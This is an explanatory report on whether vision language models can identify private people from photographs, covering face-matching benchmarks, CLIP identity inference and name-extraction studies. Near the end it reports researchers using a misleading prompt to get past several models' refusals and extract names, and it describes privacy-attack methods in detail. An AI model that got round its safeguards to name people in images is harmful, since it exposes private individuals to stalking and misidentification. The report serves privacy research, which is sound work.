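# Removing the ability of vision language models to identify private individuals from images

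## What does it mean for a model to identify a private person from an image?

A vision language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users upload photographs and ask about them, and many of the photographs show other people. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports on a sample of early traffic to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A fifth of the prompts were general requests to explain or describe a picture, including "who is this?" Developers and researchers have since tried several ways of stopping VLMs from answering that question about people who are not public figures. Whether a method can work depends on how the model would have arrived at the name.

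Imagine a photograph from a primary school's spring fair. A woman stands behind a table of seedlings, wearing a paper badge with her first name on it. A banner behind her shows the school's name. A man leans on the table beside her, and a girl in a football shirt walks through the background. The woman is a bookkeeper for a small firm, has never been in the news, and keeps her only social media account private. Someone who has the photograph gives it to a VLM to find out her full name.

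### Four routes to a name

The model might name her using only what it learned in training. This requires training data that contained her face together with her name. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people who appear in few images online. The model therefore probably couldn't identify the woman at the fair this way, even if developers did nothing to prevent it.

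Face verification requires less of the model, which only has to decide whether two images show the same person, without naming anyone. If the user already has a captioned staff photograph from the firm's website, the model can compare the two faces and the user can get the name from the caption. Comparing pictures is an ordinary use of these systems. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending images to its Claude models, suggests asking how images differ and gives a limit of 600 images per request for some models.

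Contextual identification uses clues other than the face, such as a badge, a place or a companion. Here the badge shows a first name and the banner shows a school, which together may leave only a few candidates. This could work even if the woman had her back to the camera.

With a search tool, a model can use information that isn't stored in its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. A VLM connected to a search engine could find a page listing the school's fair committee. Face search services such as PimEyes and Clearview AI, which The Decoder contrasted with GPT-4, search by the face itself, so a VLM with access to one would not need to recognise anybody. In practice, identification combines these routes. For example, the model takes a search term from the banner, finds a captioned photograph, and compares the faces to confirm who the person is.

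*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li et al., 2025) tested several of these abilities separately. It used 40 fictional people, each with ten images and a written profile, to test more than 50 VLMs. One task was to decide whether different images showed the same person. Another was to reason from a face to a location to an identity, and a third was to match known attributes to the right person across several samples. The paper reports that 60% of widely used VLMs could do this kind of linking, with accuracy of up to 80%. Because the people were fictional, the models could not have relied on memory of real individuals. However, the models were given the evidence, which someone with one photograph from a school fair would first have to collect.

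### How a VLM turns a face into words

Most open vision language models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, the usual reference point. Its image encoder turns the picture into a set of features, Z. The projector, a single matrix W in the original version, multiplies those features to give H = W·Z, a sequence of vectors that are each the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes these vectors as if they were extra words in front of the user's question. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small neural network and used a higher-resolution encoder, and Qwen2-VL follows the same general plan with a different language model, as *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025) describes.

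*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the two stages of LLaVA's training. In the first, only the projector is trained, using pairs of images and captions. In the second, the projector and parameters in the language model are trained together on questions and answers about images, many of them written by GPT-4. The image encoder stays frozen in both stages, so whatever it can detect about a face, it learned before LLaVA's training began. Trying to remove a person later by changing only the language model would leave that ability in place.

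In LLaVA that encoder comes from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or the text. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, which it collected from the internet using 500,000 web queries, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024).

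A batch of four photographs and their four captions has sixteen possible photograph-caption pairings, of which four are right and twelve are wrong. For each pairing, CLIP computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the right pairings and lower that of the wrong ones. In general, a batch of N pairs has N right pairings and N² − N wrong ones (*Fine-Grained Classification*, 2025), and the loss counts errors in both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image.

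This procedure isn't specific to faces or names, but captions on the web often contain names, and each time a face appears with the same name, training pulls the two embeddings closer. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) tested this effect on photographs of celebrities. Given 1,000 names to choose from, CLIP picked the right one 43.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, using only associations from its general training. The bookkeeper has few, if any, captioned photographs on the web. But a model can still embed her face, and if two photographs of her produce similar embeddings, it can match them even if her name was never in its training data.

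### Describing, guessing and retrieving

A model that writes "a woman in a green apron is selling tomato plants" has described the woman without identifying her, and there are good reasons to preserve the ability to describe people. OpenAI tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people and people with low vision, and by September 2023 the trial had 16,000 testers. They repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including those of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. In response, OpenAI designed safeguards that would let the product describe faces without naming people. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks a model to identify the real person in a photograph, and the model declines but offers to discuss the costume and the scene. The model also suggests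 a link to a fictional character, which the paper treats as speculation.

Guessing a person's attributes is a separate activity, and a less clearly defined one. A model that is asked "what job does she have?" and answers "teacher" because of the school banner is guessing. OpenAI calls answers that neither the image nor the text supports "ungrounded inferences". A guess at somebody's age or occupation usually fits thousands of people. The person may not even exist. *PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that grades people by their visibility online, includes an example in which a version of LLaVA-1.5 gave a specific street address for a face made by an image generator. Somebody may live at an address like that, so the answer is not harmless, but removing identities from the model would not fix it because there was no one to identify.

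Recalling facts about a named person is a separate step from identifying them by their face, and a text-only model can do it. When an evaluator shows a model a photograph and asks for the person's date of birth, the model must connect the face to an identity and then recall the date for that identity. If the answer is wrong, the evaluator can't tell which step failed. A countermeasure that stops the model from connecting the face to an identity may still leave the date available to anyone who types the name.

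Sun and colleagues represent noticing and linking as two functions. Φ takes an image x and returns a set of attributes, and Ψ takes those attributes and the context and returns either an individual or nobody. If Ψ(Φ(x)) is the person in question, the risk is a large value λ; otherwise it is a much smaller value ε. The formula captures why "woman, apron, seedlings" is less worrying than a full name. But it handles mistaken identity badly. If a model confidently names a different parent at the school, the risk is only ε, although that parent may now receive whatever attention the user intended for the bookkeeper.

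### Who counts as a private individual

A private individual is a person who is not a public figure and has little or no presence online. The woman at the fair meets both conditions, but many people meet only one, or meet both only some of the time.

A local official has a public role but perhaps very little exposure. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, distinguishes between kinds of information. A model should give out an elected mayor's office telephone number but decline to give the mayor's personal number. Under the Spec, models should also withhold private information even if it is available somewhere online. This rule is sensible for telephone numbers but harder to apply to faces. If the woman with the seedlings also sat on the town council, her name would be public at a council meeting, but whether it should be public at a plant stall is debatable.

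An academic may have a captioned portrait on a university page and a list of publications, but little or no public role. Shahariar and colleagues place academics and regional celebrities in a "gray zone", where information is discoverable but not widely known. A person in one viral video may get more exposure than most politicians without having sought it. Millions of people may have seen the person's face while few know the name. Search results about the person may fade within a year, but a model trained before then keeps what it learned.

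A child in a parent's post has no public role and gave no meaningful consent, but the caption may well contain the child's name, and CLIP learns from such pairs of images and captions. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (Tsaprazlis, Feng et al., 2025) presents a taxonomy of visual privacy risks with a separate category for children's images, noting that most existing datasets have no such label. Another category covers people who end up in the background of someone else's picture. The girl in the football shirt belongs in both. The taxonomy also separates biometric data, such as facial features, from demographic details and from landmarks that reveal a location. It deliberately leaves out combinations of risks, so it cannot represent a badge and a banner that identify someone only in combination.

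Test sets are also vague about who counts as a private person. OpenAI's 2023 evaluation distinguished celebrities, public servants and politicians, semi-private individuals, and private individuals, and it used photographs of employees for both of the last two groups. Employees of a well-known technology company are a convenient sample, but they are probably easier to find online than an ordinary private individual such as a bookkeeper.

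Any rule that protects only private individuals is also circular. To apply it to a face, the model has to determine whether the face belongs to a public figure, and the obvious way to do that is to recognise the person. A developer can avoid this problem by forbidding the model to name anyone, but the model would then also refuse to name a head of state at a press conference.

### What the countermeasures aim at

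Developers can filter the data before they train a model. OpenAI, for instance, excludes websites that mainly aggregate personal information and removes duplicate content, partly so that its models are less likely to learn about private individuals. After training, developers can use unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, called the forget set. The retain set is the data on which its behaviour should stay the same. Localised editing is narrower and changes only the parameters believed to store a given piece of knowledge. Developers can also use training or written instructions to make the model refuse when asked, which changes its response but leaves the knowledge in place.

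| Route | Where the name comes from | Must the model have learned about the person? | Countermeasures aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming from memory | The model's parameters | Yes | Filtering, unlearning, localised editing, refusal |
| Face verification | A photograph the user can already put a name to | No | Refusal |
| Contextual identification | Clues in the picture, plus general knowledge | Usually not | Refusal |
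| Lookup through a search tool | Web pages or a face database | No | Refusal, including refusal to run the search |

The imbalance in the table makes it hard to remove the ability to identify private people, because filtering, unlearning and editing all target naming from memory, the route least likely to succeed against someone with hardly any captioned photographs. A developer could delete every picture of the bookkeeper from the training data and the model would still compare faces, because it learned to do that from pictures of other people. Removing all faces from the data might weaken this ability, but it would also damage the descriptions that blind users asked for. Refusal can in principle cover every route, provided that the model detects that the user is trying to identify someone. This is easy when the user asks "Who is this?" but harder when the user asks "What does the badge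 say?", which is usually an innocent question.

### Cannot and will not

A model that refuses to identify someone may still have the information and ability to do so, unlike a model that cannot identify them. The two cases can look the same from the outside, and developers' own documents do not clearly separate them. Anthropic tells developers in the same sentence that they cannot use Claude to name people in images and that Claude refuses such requests. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations*, a page about its Nova models, likewise describes naming people as an unsupported capability and adds that the models will refuse.

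Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a collection of the standing instructions for Claude in the company's own apps, shows a model being told not to identify people rather than being made unable to. The instructions for the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 told it to respond as if it were "completely face blind", and never to imply that it recognised anyone. A model that could not recognise faces would have little need for this instruction, although the instruction might also prevent wrong guesses. Anthropic notes that updates to these prompts do not apply to its programming interface, so a safeguard that exists only in the prompt does not carry over when the model is used there.

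A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model is unable to identify a person or has only been trained not to. OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and that it had steered the model's accuracy on them to 0%. Both figures describe the model's output after OpenAI had trained it to decline, and they would be the same whether the model could recognize every face in the test or none. When people have almost no online presence, it is more likely that the model is unable to identify them. Shahariar and colleagues checked a sample of open models' answers about such people, and none of the names was correct.

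Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, draw a related distinction between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. The standard way to remove information is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch, which is often too expensive for large models. Some methods need less retraining and still guarantee that the deleted data have no influence, while others adjust the trained model and only approximate that result. Bogen and colleagues also warn that removal guarantees less than it seems to. A model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because it generalises from its other training data.

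A claim that a model cannot identify a person in a photograph must specify the method of identification. A model may be unable to name a bookkeeper from memory but still able to match her photograph to a staff portrait. Even for a single method, a refusal is not enough to show inability. It must also be impossible to recover the name by rewording the question, training the model further, or examining its embeddings directly.

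## How accurately can vision language models match faces?

Linking the bookkeeper's photograph from the school fair to a staff portrait depends on face verification, which researchers test with pairs of photographs. Each pair shows either the same person twice or two different people. The model either answers yes or no, or scores how similar the faces are. For scores, researchers choose a threshold and count every pair at or above it as a match.

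The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs the model wrongly calls the same person. The true match rate (TMR) is the share of same-person pairs it correctly matches. The false non-match rate is 1 − TMR. Suppose a test has 3,000 pairs of each kind, and a model matches 300 of the different-person pairs and misses 150 of the same-person pairs. Its FMR is 10% and its TMR is 95%. Its accuracy, the share of all 6,000 pairs it judges correctly, is 92.5%.

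Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but also the TMR. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR equals the share of true matches the model misses. A lower EER is better, and 50% is no better than guessing. Accuracy and EER weigh the two kinds of error equally, but the errors have different consequences. A missed match leaves the bookkeeper unidentified, while a false match can put her name on a stranger's photo or the wrong name on hers.

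### Yes-or-no tests of open models

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested 27 open VLMs on standard benchmarks for specialised face recognition models. Each dataset supplied 6,000 pairs of images, half of them showing the same person, and the model had to say "yes" or "no" to whether each pair matched. The best known dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), contains web photographs with varied lighting, poses and backgrounds. Other datasets make the comparison harder by adding a gap in age or a change in pose. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters.

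| Model | LFW | Different ages (CALFW) | 30-year gap (AgeDB-30) | Different poses (CPLFW) | Front and profile (CFP-FP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.92 | 59.08 | 52.27 | 72.30 | 79.20 |
| InternVL3-38B | 90.10 | 61.37 | 55.72 | 71.20 | 72.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.48 | 69.08 | 59.07 | 73.43 | 79.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.32 | 64.48 | 59.07 | 66.15 | 69.70 |
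| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.28 | 71.95 | 66.03 | 75.28 | 86.93 |
| Specialised model (IResNet-50) | 99.83 | 95.45 | 98.28 | 92.08 | 98.27 |

On LFW, Qwen2-VL-7B made about 400 errors in 6,000 pairs, and the specialised model made about 10. When the photographs were taken 30 years apart, Qwen2-VL-7B made about 2,000 errors and the specialised model made about 100. An open VLM of this generation could often match two recent, clear pictures of the same person, but it was poor at linking an adult to a school photograph.

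Thirteen of the 27 models averaged below 54%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50.00% on every dataset, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every pair. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was ten points less accurate on LFW than the 7B version, and InternVL3-38B averaged less than half a point higher than InternVL3-8B, a model about a fifth of its size.

### Newer models and stricter thresholds

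In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open VLMs on a small set of LFW pairs, then tested the best four on 200,000 pairs. They asked each model for a similarity score between 0 and 1. The equal error rate was 1.30% for Gemma4-31B, 1.52% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 2.99% for Ovis-2.6-30B and 3.29% for InternVL3-8B.

Much of the apparent improvement from 93.28% accuracy for Qwen2-VL-7B to 98.7% a year later (an EER of 1.30%) could come from the test design. The same InternVL3-8B model scored about 88% on the earlier test and about 97% on the later one. The later test used scores with a tuned threshold and the original pictures, whereas the earlier one used cropped faces.

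The same caution applies to the paper's finding that VLMs beat specialised models, whose EERs were about 5.6%. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports about 99.7% accuracy on LFW for ArcFace, a specialised model. In the test by Estrada-Real and colleagues, the specialised models missed about 6% of same-person pairs at every strict threshold. That rate hardly changed with the threshold, which suggests a problem with a fixed set of pairs, perhaps in how they were cropped, more than a general weakness at comparing faces.

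At strict thresholds, the VLMs did much worse than their EERs suggest. With the FMR held to 0.1%, Gemma4-31B missed 6.88% of same-person pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B missed 15.50%. With the FMR held to 0.01%, they missed 21.38% and 42.65%. This is partly because VLMs tend to give round scores, mostly in steps of 0.05, so many pairs share a score and no threshold can separate them.

In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) found the same problem in smaller models. They asked nine open VLMs, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two images were to show the same person. They dropped one model because it produced only two different scores. They tested the others on IJB-C, a benchmark that represents each person with a set of photographs and video frames. Five of the eight could reach an FMR of 0.1%, according to the paper's detailed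 results, though the number is four in its text. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a TMR of 26.39% at that FMR. ArcFace had a TMR of about 91% on IJB-C at an FMR of 0.001%, which is a hundred times stricter.

The number of photographs of a person also seems to affect accuracy. FaceLLM-8B, a VLM with extra training on faces, had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.13% on IJB-C but 29.46% on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), and Qwen2-VL-7B had 8.54% and 34.39%. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference to their method, which compared every image in one person's set with every image in the other's and averaged the scores. The sets had about 20 images each in IJB-C and fewer than four in RFW. If they are right, the RFW results better indicate how accurately these models would match somebody with only a few pictures online.

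### From one pair to a million people

Even a low false match rate (FMR) can make a search useless if the gallery, the collection of faces to search, is large. The expected number of false matches is the FMR multiplied by the number of other people in the gallery. Suppose someone compares the picture from the fair with a gallery of one million people that includes the bookkeeper. At an FMR of 0.1%, about 1,000 strangers would match. Going by its LFW result, Gemma4-31B would also match the bookkeeper about 93% of the time, but the user couldn't tell her from the strangers. ArcFace, at an FMR of 0.001%, would produce about 10 false matches.

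Suppose the user knows where she works and has 30 staff portraits. The expected number of false matches is 0.03 at an FMR of 0.1%, and about 0.4 at 1.30%, the FMR at Gemma4-31B's equal error point. A VLM that is too inaccurate to search a country may therefore be good enough once a badge or a banner has reduced the candidates to a few dozen. The calculation assumes that the people in the gallery differ from one another as much as those in the test pairs, so a gallery of women of about the same age would probably produce more false matches.

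Vision language models are also slow at matching faces. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days per model on one high-end graphics processor to compare 10,000 pairs of image sets. Dedicated face search engines are faster because they compute an embedding for each picture once and then compare the embeddings.

A user may not need a model to compare a single pair of faces. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites an average human accuracy of 89.9% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses nearly ideal photographs. On the harder Kent Face Matching Test, 60 untrained people averaged 66%. These tests used different pictures from the VLM benchmarks, so the scores do not show whether people or models are more accurate. They do suggest that a VLM is mainly useful for going through several hundred portraits, which would tire a person.

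### Differences between demographic groups

The risk of a wrong match differs between racial groups. On RFW, all eight models that Öztürk and colleagues analysed had their highest EER on African faces. FaceLLM-8B's EER was 35.25% for African faces, 29.13% for Indian faces, 27.87% for Caucasian faces and 21.23% for Asian faces. On IJB-C, by contrast, Caucasian faces had the highest EER in five of the eight models, although studies of specialised systems have often found more errors for darker-skinned people. The IJB-C sample had only 670 to 800 comparisons within each of the three smaller groups, so gaps of a percentage point or two on that dataset may be noise.

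These group figures use a separate threshold for each group, which hides part of the problem because a user would normally apply one threshold to everyone. At FaceLLM-8B's overall EER threshold on RFW, the highest group FMR was 4.76 times the lowest and 47.8 percentage points above it, which implies rates of roughly 61% and 13%.

The form of the question can also change which group a model matches best. In the yes-or-no test by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, Qwen2-VL-7B was most accurate on Caucasian faces (76.68%) and least accurate on African faces (60.40%), with Asian faces at 65.55%. When the test used scores and a separate threshold for each group, the same model did best on Asian faces. A yes-or-no answer applies the model's own cut-off to every group, which may explain the change. The specialised model was between 97.73% and 99.33% accurate on all four groups in the yes-or-no test.

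Differences between women and men were smaller. On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B had an EER of 5.37% for women and 4.82% for men, and the largest gap for any model was 3.77 percentage points. A model can also have similar error rates across groups because it performs poorly on all of them. Ovis1.5's differences between groups on RFW were among the smallest, but it was close to guessing for every group.

### Commercial models

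Less is known about commercial models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left them out because of restrictions in the datasets' licences. Estrada-Real and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT reached 93.50% on LFW, about the same as Qwen2-VL-7B's later result.

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 5,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 800 concerned face recognition, including 300 on identifying celebrities. In a typical matching question, the model must choose which of several images shows the same person as the first image. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 70.00% of the face recognition questions correctly and GPT-4o 55.62%, compared with 65.50% for people, 81.87% for specialised models and 26.88% for random choice.

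Those percentages can't be compared directly with the LFW scores. Guessing gets about 25% of these questions right, compared with 50% on LFW, a question may require several comparisons, and the difficulty depends on the wrong options. When Narayan and colleagues replaced random wrong options with plausible ones in questions about age, one model's accuracy fell from 88% to 53%. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so their scores understate the ability of commercial models that decline to discuss faces.

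The more recent *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on images of forehead creases. GPT-4o did best among the models without special training, with an EER of 18.22% and a TMR of 52% (26 of 50 same-person pairs). These results are weak evidence about what current commercial models could do with two ordinary portraits, because the sample was small, a whole face offers far more to compare than a forehead, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

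### What training on faces adds

*FaceLLM* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) shows how much a modest amount of extra training can change a model. The researchers trained InternVL3 further on 87,632 questions and answers about 10,954 face images. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which describe features such as expression, skin texture and face shape, but not who the person is or whether two pictures show the same person.

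They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights W unchanged and learns a small correction:

W̃ = W + (α/r)·AB

A and B are narrow matrices that together have far fewer numbers than W, r is their rank (8 here), and α controls the size of the correction. The researchers applied the correction only to the language model and kept the image encoder frozen, so any improvement had to come from better use of visual features that the encoder already produced.

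The improvement in matching was small but fairly consistent. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 87.92% to 90.65% on LFW and from 52.27% to 53.38% across 30-year age gaps, and its FaceXBench recognition score rose from 62.00% to 62.50%. FaceLLM-8B's clear lead in the IJB-C test is harder to interpret, because some or all of it may have come from the base model, InternVL3-8B, which Öztürk and colleagues did not include.

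Training a VLM on images without faces can also make it better at matching faces. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small VLMs to match abstract squiggles across 1,000 pairs of images. Afterwards, Qwen3-VL-2B was 16% better at matching faces and Gemma3-4B was 8.7% better. A developer who removed every face from the fine-tuning data could still improve face matching by accident, because it partly depends on a general ability to compare visual details.

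### Matching a face without naming it

A model can match faces it has never seen before, so its verification score is weak evidence of whether it can name anyone. Shahgir and colleagues tested face matching with artificial faces that belong to no real person. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the matching face from four options 65.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The model's accuracy was 83.9% on celebrities it could recognise. The researchers made all the test images with the same image generator and used only East Asian men, so that the model could not rely on differences in image quality, gender or ethnicity. When they decoded the models' internal states, they found celebrities' names emerging in the later layers. A model can apparently match famous faces by naming the person in each picture and comparing the names, which it cannot do for strangers. Some of the benchmark results above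 may therefore overstate accuracy for private people, because CFP-FP consists of celebrities and RFW's images come from a celebrity collection.

These scores may also be too low. When Shahgir and colleagues compared the internal representations of the artificial faces directly, instead of asking the model for an answer in words, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 74.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 41.1% to 70.8% for the 2B version. Estrada-Real and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an open version of CLIP, with no chatbot attached, had a TMR of 81.73% on LFW at an FMR of 0.01%. A VLM that answers at random may still contain an encoder that separates faces well, and anyone who can download the model can use that encoder.

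On FaceXBench, GPT-4o correctly answered 78% of the questions about matching clear faces but only 28% of those about naming celebrities, roughly what random choice would give. Refusals may account for much of the gap, since Narayan and colleagues found that GPT-4o often declined to answer questions about age, gender and race. Whatever the cause, judging GPT-4o by its celebrity score alone would underestimate what it could do with the bookkeeper's staff portrait, though its matching score doesn't measure whether it knew her name.

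## Do models learn the names of people who appear rarely in their training data?

A model can name the bookkeeper from memory only if its training data paired her face with her name. Suppose the web has two such pairs, her staff portrait and a captioned picture in a running club's newsletter. Both could easily have ended up in a training set. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. It estimates that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of résumés, and at least 100 million images of real faces that its face-blurring tool missed.

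It is harder to find out whether a model learns a name from one or two pictures among billions. Most of the evidence comes from celebrities, because they have enough public photographs for a proper test and the test is less likely to violate their privacy.

### Confirming a name the tester already has

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, developed a test called identity inference, which checks whether a model's training data included a particular person. Someone could use it to audit a model and then ask the developer to delete their data. The tester needs the person's name, some photographs, and the ability to query the model. For the bookkeeper, it would work as follows:

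1. The tester collects up to 30 photographs of her and a list of 1,000 names that includes hers.
2. The tester inserts each name into 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of X".
3. For each photograph and template, CLIP compares the photograph with all 1,000 captions. The name in the most similar caption gets that photograph's vote.
4. For each template, the name with the most votes wins.
5. The score S is the number of templates for which her real name wins.

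If z is her real name and z*ₙ is the winning name for template n, the score is

S = 1(z*₁ = z) + 1(z*₂ = z) + … + 1(z*₂₁ = z)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Hintersdorf and colleagues counted a person as detected if S was at least 1, so one win out of 21 was enough.

The researchers first trained small CLIP models on a dataset of 2.8 million image-text pairs, whose creators had replaced names in the captions with general words such as "actor". They added captioned photographs of 100 actors and left out another 100 for comparison. They also tested existing models trained on LAION-400M, a web dataset of 400 million pairs, using 144 actors and other celebrities whose names appeared fewer than 300 times in its captions.

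| Training data | Appearances per person | Share of people detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million pairs | 1 | 24.9% |
| 2.8 million pairs | 10 | About two in three |
| 2.8 million pairs | 75 | More than 95% |
| 400 million pairs | 25 to 50 | About three in five |
| 400 million pairs | Fewer than 300 | More than 69% |

The false positive rate, the share of people outside the training data whom the test wrongly detected, was below 1.8% for the small models and 0% for the LAION models. The 0% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only eight people. Even if the true rate were 30%, a sample of eight would have about a 6% chance of producing no false positives. The sample was small because all 507 actors on the researchers' original list were in LAION-400M. The researchers then looked up 18 European celebrities to find people who weren't in the dataset, but 10 of them were, which left eight.

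The 24.9% figure for a single appearance also needs qualification. The small models were trained on each "single" image 50 times. The other captions contained no names, so the models had few other names to associate with the same faces. A picture in a newsletter would have much less effect on a model trained on billions of image-caption pairs.

A later replication casts some doubt on how strongly detection depends on the number of photographs. In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained similar models and ran the same test with only three photographs per person. For one type of model, the test detected 40.3% of people who had one photograph in the training data and 40.0% of those who had 75. But the paper reports an accuracy of 68% for this test, while its error rates imply about 61% with equal numbers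 of people inside and outside the training data.

Cheng and colleagues also developed a test that needs only a name and access to the model's weights. It repeatedly searches for an image that matches the name and checks whether the results are similar. For people with one training photograph, its accuracy was 91.7% on one type of image encoder and 68.4% on a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. The test can show that a name was in the training data, but it can't identify anyone in a photograph.

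### Why a correct name can be a coincidence

Names carry information about gender, age and ethnicity, which can help a model guess the right one. If a list contains only one Korean woman's name, a model may choose it for a photograph of a Korean woman it has never seen. False positives may therefore be more likely than Hintersdorf and colleagues argue, since they give the model only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the right name for a photograph.

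*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) shows when this kind of calculation is valid. If someone draws the true item at random from a list, independently of the model, then a model that wasn't trained on that item has a chance of at most 1 divided by the length of the list of ranking it first. Parents don't choose names this way, so the bound doesn't apply to identity inference.

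They also argue that nobody can measure the true false positive rate for a large commercial model, because that would mean retraining it without the person's data. They consider extracting the data itself from the model to be stronger evidence. Their argument is most convincing for long passages of text, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance, while a first and last name is much easier to guess.

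### Extracting a name the tester does not have

Identity inference requires the bookkeeper's name, so it would be little use to someone who has only the photograph from the school fair. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, a 2025 conference paper by Webster and Furon, covers both confirming a known name and extracting an unknown one. A tester can confirm a known name just by checking how often it comes first, but extracting a name means deciding whether to believe the top name without knowing the answer. Webster and Furon's method compares the top name with the runner-up and gives no answer if the two are close.

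The researchers used VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of about 8,000 people, roughly a quarter of whom are not white. They counted about 7,000 of these people as members of the training data because their names appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs. The other 1,000 served as non-members. For the wrong answers, or distractors, the researchers used up to about a million names of living people from English Wikipedia.

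The table shows the percentage of members the confirmation test detected at false positive rates of 0.25% and 1%. It compares the original design, which used 999 distractors, with a version that used all the Wikipedia names but only ten photographs per person.

| CLIP model | 0.25%, original | 0.25%, million names | 1%, original | 1%, million names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 13.5 | 25.9 | 54.5 | 52.8 |
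| ViT-G-14 | 16.7 | 34.6 | 55.4 | 60.8 |
| ViT-H-14 | 19.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 57.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 21.4 | 25.1 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

More distractors usually improved the test, probably because a varied list makes it harder to guess the right name from ethnicity or gender alone. The results at 0.25% are less certain because that rate is only two or three people out of 1,000.

Extraction from ViT-G-14 yielded the names of 32.5% of the people at 99.5% precision, meaning that 99.5% of the names the model gave were correct. This took all the available photographs, several hundred per person on average. With ten per person, the share fell to 18.7%. The other models trained on LAION-2B yielded between 0.65% and 23.2% at the same precision with all the photographs. At 95% precision, all five models yielded between 38% and 48%, so the large differences at 99.5% may come from a handful of confident mistakes.

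Extraction also depended on the face being visible. At 95% precision, the researchers extracted 44.8% of names from ViT-G-14 using ordinary head-and-shoulders crops, 25.9% using crops tight to the face, and 0.03% when they heavily blurred the face and left the rest of the picture unchanged. Hair and clothing seem to have helped, but they were almost useless without a visible face. The researchers could extract names even from models trained on images with blurred faces.

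Webster and Furon don't report results by number of appearances, but they counted anyone whose name appeared in ten captions or fewer as a non-member. At the threshold where the million-name test detected 53% to 61% of members, it detected only 1% of non-members. This suggests CLIP models trained on billions of pairs seldom learn to name people with so few captions. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 1,000 non-members had no captions at all. If most had none, the result is weak evidence about people with a few captions, such as the bookkeeper.

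### Naming people with a full vision language model

CLIP can only choose among names that the tester supplies, but a full VLM can produce a name itself. Webster and Furon showed several VLMs one photograph of each of 4,000 people from the same collection. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Pixtral-12B refused direct requests for a name, so the researchers used a misleading prompt instead.

The researchers asked the models for about ten names per person and counted a success if any of them was right. GPT-4o succeeded for 52.5% of the 4,000 people, compared with 33.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22.8% for Qwen2-72B and 8.4% for Pixtral-12B, but a user would still have to work out which name to believe. When the researchers used a CLIP model to filter the suggestions to 95% precision, GPT-4o's share fell to 22.3%, or about 890 people. Both of GPT-4o's figures are high for a model whose developer had trained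 it not to name people, and newer models may recognise more faces.

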